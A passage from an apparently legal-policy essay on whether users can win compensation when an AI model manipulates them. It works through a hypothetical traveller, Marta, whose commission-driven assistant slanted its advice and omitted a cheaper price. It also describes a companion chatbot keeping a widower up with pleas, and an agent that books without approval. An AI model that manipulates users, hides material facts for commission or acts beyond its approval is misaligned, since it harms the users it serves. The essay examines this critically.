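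Critics call both proposals vague. A chatbot company can't easily know in advance which compliments respect a user's capacity to reflect. Vagueness is a serious objection to heavy fines, but less so to compensation, where courts have long applied open standards. For example, English and American judges can undo a gift or contract obtained by abusing a position of trust, though they have never had a complete list of what counts as abuse. A narrow right like Sunstein's would also be much clearer than a general one.

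The other common objection is that the law already covers this, and in Marta's case it largely does. Since May 2022, EU consumer law has required countries to give people harmed by unfair commercial practices individual remedies, including compensation and, where relevant, a lower price or an end to the contract. Laws against fraud and misrepresentation also cover many false statements.

The overlap is smaller where nobody has bought anything or been lied to. For example, a widower's free companion chatbot might keep him up every night with pleas and teasers. The AI Act's ban might apply if the harm became serious enough, but the Act gives him no claim for damages. A right not to be manipulated would be most useful to people like him, but Sunstein's starting point would miss them because they have lost sleep and company rather than money.

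### One claim, from suspicion to refund

Suppose Marta never saw the warning or asked for a table. She booked the Alder for four nights on her assistant's advice and paid €140 more than the guesthouse would have cost.

Marta probably wouldn't suspect anything on her own. In the AI Watchdog experiment, people without protection flagged fewer than 4% of the manipulative messages. But a colleague happens to have stayed at the guesthouse and mentions the price, so Marta rereads the conversation and sees that the assistant left it out.

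She sends an access request, and within a month she has the transcript and the assistant's notes about her. They prove what the assistant wrote but not why. The uneven adjectives could be an accident, and the company holds the commission agreement and any internal test results. A consumer authority could demand these, but it might be busy with larger cases. Without the agreement, her lawyer could only complain about the assistant's tone.

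Say a journalist then publishes the agreement. Marta still has to show that the slant made her book the Alder. A court could use the same estimate as a regulator enforcing the AI Act's ban. If a share $q_0$ of travellers choose an Alder hotel after neutral advice and $q_1$ after slanted advice, the chance that the slant swayed any one Alder guest is $(q_1 - q_0)/q_1$. Many courts decide civil cases on whether something is more likely than not, and

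$$\frac{q_1 - q_0}{q_1} > \frac{1}{2} \quad\text{only if}\quad q_1 > 2q_0.$$

A guest who relies on statistics alone can therefore win only if the slant more than doubles the number of people who choose the hotel. Suppose it raises the share from 30% to 50%. Out of 1,000 travellers, 500 book an Alder hotel, 200 of them because of the slant. Each guest has only a 40% chance of being one of those 200, so all 500 could lose in court, even though the company misled 200 of them, who lost €28,000 in total.

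Marta can improve her odds by showing that she had given a budget of €140 a night. The Alder cost €165, so a judge may well believe that she would have refused it if she had seen both prices. A collective action could avoid the problem by proving the total loss and dividing it equally, which would give each of the 500 guests €56. That would overpay some guests and underpay others, and not every country's courts would allow it.

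New EU rules on defective products make this kind of proof easier in some cases. They treat software as a product and apply to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume that a defect caused the damage if technical complexity makes this too hard to prove. The rules cover medically recognised harm to mental health, so they could help someone who became depressed after months of using a companion chatbot. They don't cover purely financial losses like Marta's.

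Her case would be simpler if the assistant had been an agent that bought the room without asking her. The log would show a payment and no approval, and nobody would have to work out what she would otherwise have chosen. For this reason, overreach will often be easier to prove than manipulation.

She can sue for the €140 in a small claims court. In the EU, these courts also handle cross-border disputes of up to €5,000, mostly in writing. An American may find that the terms of service require private arbitration and bar class actions. In both places, the travel company's cheapest response is to refund the €140 as soon as she files. She then gets everything she asked for, but no court examines the commission, and the assistant keeps recommending the Alder to other users.
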